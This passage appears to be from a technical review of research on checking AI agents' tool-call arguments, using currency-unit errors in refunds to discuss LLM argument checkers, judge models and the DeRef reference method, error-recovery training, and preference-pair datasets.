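Many constraints on an argument appear only in a tool's prose description, where ordinary code can't check them. *Gecko* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a second language model to check them. Rules first check names, types and ranges. The second model then compares the proposed arguments with the schema and the user's task to find values that have the right type but the wrong meaning, such as "Apple Inc." in a field that expects the stock ticker AAPL.

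On a set of single calls, the rules caught every error of form. The second model caught 71% of errors of meaning when it was GPT-4o and 63% when it was Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model. Neither rejected a correct argument. A number in the wrong unit is an error of meaning, so *Gecko* comes close to testing the problem, but Zhang and colleagues don't give a catch rate for units.

The second model raised no false alarms, but this needs to be confirmed on far more calls. If 0.5% of refunds were misread, and the model caught 70% of those but also wrongly stopped 1% of correct refunds, only about a quarter of the refunds it stopped would be misread.

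*Gecko* also simulates the tool from its schema, so that an agent can rehearse a task before using the real one. The rehearsal could give false confidence in a wrong amount. If the schema doesn't specify dollars or cents, a simulated refund tool can accept either 42 or 4200 and return a believable success message.

LeVine, Evers and colleagues (2026), in *RubricRefine*, tested a check for agents that write short programs to call several tools. Before the program runs, a model writes a list of requirements from the task and the tools' documentation, checks the program against the list and sends it back for repair, for up to five rounds. On tasks that pass results from one tool to another, average success across seven models rose from 62% to 86%. A rival method, which ran each program and let the agent revise it after seeing the output, reached 74%. LeVine and colleagues explain that this method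 retried only when a program crashed, while most faulty programs ran to the end without an error message. A program that issues a refund in the wrong unit also runs without an error message.

Two of their other results are less encouraging for payments. The method brought no gain on a benchmark made up mostly of single calls, and a refund is usually a single call. The method still helped when they cut the documentation short, but it made results worse when the documentation gave wrong argument names. A requirement based on a description that wrongly specifies dollars would presumably push a correct call towards the error.

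### Judges Follow the Reference

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed evidence on judge models in *Judges Follow the Reference*. They tested judges that score each argument separately, from 0 to 1, for how likely it is to be correct. Their first benchmark, FC-RewardBench, has 630 requests, each with a correct call and a wrong call that a real model made. They report AUROC, the chance that a judge scores a random correct value above a random wrong one. Guessing scores 50 points and a perfect judge scores 100.

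Judges accepted correct values more often when the values appeared in the text the judge read, a difference Ma and colleagues call the derivation gap. To measure it, they set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of all correct values, then compared acceptance rates for values that did and didn't appear in the text. On two benchmarks with several steps per task, the gap was between 23 and 36 percentage points for all seven judges. On FC-RewardBench it was small overall, but it ranged from 14 to 51 points for default values, which the user never mentions, even though the judge could read them in the schema. Increasing model size from 4 billion to 27 billion parameters didn't remove the gap.

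Their remedy, DeRef, adds a step before the judge. A separate model reads the full conversation and the schema, but not the proposed value, and writes what the value should be and why. The judge then reads this reference along with its usual input. For the four judges in the main experiments, the results on FC-RewardBench were:

| Judge | AUROC alone | AUROC with DeRef | Gap on defaults alone | Gap on defaults with DeRef |
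|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLM | 72.5 | 89.6 | 31.9 | 3.8 |
| Jev | 90.8 | 93.3 | 20.3 | 10.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.8 | 89.5 | 14.4 | −3.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 92.0 | 93.4 | 36.0 | 12.1 |

The weaker judges gained most from DeRef. For Qwen3.8-27B, an older method that shows the judge a corrected version of the call did about as well, at 93.7. Even with DeRef, Qwen3.8-27B accepted 13% of the wrong values on this benchmark at a threshold of 0.5. Writing the reference took about 2.4 seconds, an acceptable delay before a refund.

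The second model, which writes the reference, is less likely to endorse a wrong value if it hasn't seen the proposed one. When Ma and colleagues tested this on FC-RewardBench, the second model gave the wrong value as the expected one for 10.9% of the wrong arguments when it had seen the value and 8.2% when it hadn't. On one of the multi-step benchmarks, the rates were 6.6% and 1.1%. The judges' average AUROC on that benchmark was 2.7 points higher when the second model had seen the value, but on the other two benchmarks it was lower. Since approving a wrong amount can be expensive, it is probably better to ask the second model how much the field should contain than whether 4200 is right. But even without seeing the value, the second model produced the same wrong one in 8.2% of cases, and this could also happen with units if both models default to dollars.

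### Why a judge might prefer 42 to 4200

Suppose a customer asks for $42 back, the field takes cents, and the agent correctly writes 4200. If 4200 appears nowhere in the text, the scheme used by Ma and colleagues would count it as having no source, because its matching rules recognise the same number in another format but not the same amount in another unit. The scheme would count a wrong 42 as visible, because that figure is in the customer's message.

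A judge might therefore accept the wrong 42 and reject the correct 4200. This is an inference from their results on other arguments and no experiment has tested it on amounts, but the evidence for it is fairly strong. In one experiment, the researchers moved the correct value into a tool's result, past the point where the judge's input was cut off, and left a wrong value in view. AUROC against that visible wrong value fell to between 27 and 40, so all four judges tended to score the wrong value higher. With the full text restored, the three judges that could read it recovered almost completely.

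The refund differs from that experiment because no information is missing if the schema specifies cents. The results on default values are a closer match, since the judges had the information and still did not always accept the defaults. On 142 of those defaults, restating the schema's default in an extra line changed acceptance by at most 6 points. A reference that explained why the default applied raised acceptance to between 73% and 88%. By analogy, a note that the field takes cents may help a judge less than a full derivation: the customer asked for $42, the field takes cents, so the value should be 4200.

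The judges followed wrong references too. The researchers changed only the value in the reference, from correct to wrong. On FC-RewardBench and one multi-step benchmark, the judges then accepted correct values 15 to 57 points less often and wrong values 20 to 58 points more often. If the second model misreads the unit, the judge will often approve the misreading.

The schema may also give the second model no way to tell which scale is correct. Ma and colleagues, looking for an example to print, found 14 arguments among 749 on which all four judges reversed both verdicts when the reference changed. They set aside two of these, 5.0 against 0.05 and 16 against 1600, because the schema didn't specify the unit. The first pair, for instance, could be 5% written as a percentage and as a fraction. Both pairs still counted toward the benchmark scores, so for at least two items the benchmark treats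 one scale as correct although the schema allows either. On both, the four judges endorsed whichever scale the reference used.

None of the seven judges was a large general-purpose model like those that run many agents, and such a model may do the conversion more reliably. The researchers recommend that high-stakes calls still go to a person or to a check that doesn't depend on the judge.

### Training an agent to notice its mistakes

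Li and Cai (2026), in *ReflectPO*, trained agents to recover from their own errors. They first measured how often Qwen3-8B recovers without this training. On two benchmarks of long tasks, a judge model found errors in 19.5% of the agent's steps, and the agent later corrected 18.7% of those.

The method is a form of reinforcement learning, in which training strengthens the behaviour that earns a higher score. The agent attempts each task eight times. A program then looks for points where attempts that began identically had different outcomes, and for places where an agent repeated itself. A stronger model writes a hint about what to reconsider, and the agent resumes from the saved state with the hint in view. The training signal depends on how much better the new attempt scored than the old one. The hints are left out when the model's parameters are updated, so the agent has to learn to notice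 the problem without them.

Qwen3-8B's average score on the two benchmarks rose from 39.6% to 45.4%, compared with 41.3% for Reinforce++, an established method. The share of faulty steps that the agent corrected was 2.5 percentage points higher than with Reinforce++. Reinforce++ had barely changed that share, so roughly four in five faulty steps still went uncorrected.

Li and Cai illustrate recovery with a currency error. A user asked for a budget limit equivalent to 20,000 RMB (Chinese yuan), and the tool that sets the limit takes US dollars. The agent planned to convert the amount first and use the result, but it sent both calls in the same step, one to convert 20,000 RMB and one to set the budget to 20000. The conversion returned 2,857.14, but by then the limit was $20,000, seven times too high. The agent saw the mismatch and set the limit to 2857.14.

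The agent's reasoning shows that it knew the tool's unit from the start, so a clearer argument name might not have prevented the first call. Software that refuses to run two calls together when one depends on the other would have prevented it. The example doesn't show that training caused the recovery, because the paper includes no run of the untrained model on the same task. The paper's five error categories don't include units, and it reports no recovery rate for unit errors.

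A wrong budget limit is also easy to correct, because the second call replaces the first. Refunds add up, so an agent that refunds $4,200 by mistake and then sends the correct $42 has paid out $4,242. If it first refunded 42 cents, the right correction is $41.58. An agent trained on tasks where a repeated call overwrites the earlier one could learn to resend the full amount, which can make payment errors worse.

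### Training on pairs of calls

Another approach is to train a model on pairs of good and bad calls. Direct preference optimisation makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. For the same refund in a cents field, the preferred amount could be `4200` and the rejected one `42`. In *TOUMAII*, Pötzsch, Rossgoderer and colleagues (2026) built the largest public set of preference pairs for tool calls, about 4.5 million. They took the preferred calls from existing records of successful conversations and had six small models answer the same requests. They used a small model's answer as the rejected one if it measurably differed from the record.

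In the only printed example that involves currency, the small model made a capitalization error, writing `USD` for a bitcoin price tool that takes `usd`. The researchers score each rejected call by its agreement with the recorded one, and this call got 0.79 out of 1. So did another call with one wrong argument out of two, "Lisbon" instead of "Lisboa". A refund call with the right charge and an amount 100 times too large would presumably get the same score, since the measure counts mismatched arguments and ignores how far off they are.

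The team fine-tuned a model with 3 billion parameters on four separate samples of up to 50,000 pairs, and repeated this with an earlier data set called ToolRM. They tested the results on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard benchmark for tool calls. The trained columns are averages over the four runs:

| Accuracy | Before training | ToolRM data | TOUMAII data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 37.8% | 36.0% | 37.0% |
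| Live questions | 76.5% | 75.2% | 77.6% |
| Conversations with several turns | 23.0% | 21.0% | 21.2% |
| Recognising that no tool fits | 76.0% | 77.0% | 67.5% |

Training on *TOUMAII* gave a better overall score than training on the older data. Compared with the untrained model, it improved results on the live questions but slightly lowered the overall score. The drop in the last row is a concern for fields whose unit is unknown, where an agent should ask "dollars or cents?" before acting. The training pairs include no cases in which the right answer is to call no tool, and the trained model became more inclined to call one.

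Pötzsch and colleagues also caution that a rejected call may be valid, because their check compares the call with the record without running it. If the record has `42` in a field without a unit and the small model wrote `4200`, training on the pair would teach a model to prefer dollars, which the schema doesn't support.

### Training on tools whose units vary

Neither of these projects varied the units of the tools. A training program could do so by repeating the same refund task with randomly chosen versions of the tool. Each version would take either dollars or cents, and would give the unit either in the argument's name or only in the description. The score would depend on the amount that reached the customer. Any fixed habit would fail on some versions, so only reading the schema would succeed every time.

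It is unclear whether anyone has tried this. Companies that train large models publish few details of their practice tasks, and some may already include such variations. The closest published result comes from the fine-tuning on number comparison, which raised small models' accuracy considerably but used only one question format.

The main risk is that the model learns to convert to minor units by always multiplying by 100 instead of looking up the currency's exponent. If 95% of training tasks use currencies with two decimals, this rule gets 95% of the available score, so training does little to teach the exceptions. In use, the model would get yen and Kuwaiti dinars wrong, perhaps more consistently than a model without this training, which would get some yen payments right by copying the amount unchanged.

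A developer could reduce the risk by making currencies with 0 and 3 decimal places as common in training as those with 2, and by adding invented currencies whose number of decimal places appears only in the schema or in a lookup tool. Some tools should give no unit, and the model should score on those tasks only if it asks for the unit or looks it up. The test tasks should use numbers of decimal places that never occurred in training. If a model has practised with 0, 2, 3 and 6 decimal places and correctly handles a token with 8, it has probably learned to read the number of decimal places, while a model that has memorised a list of currencies will fail.
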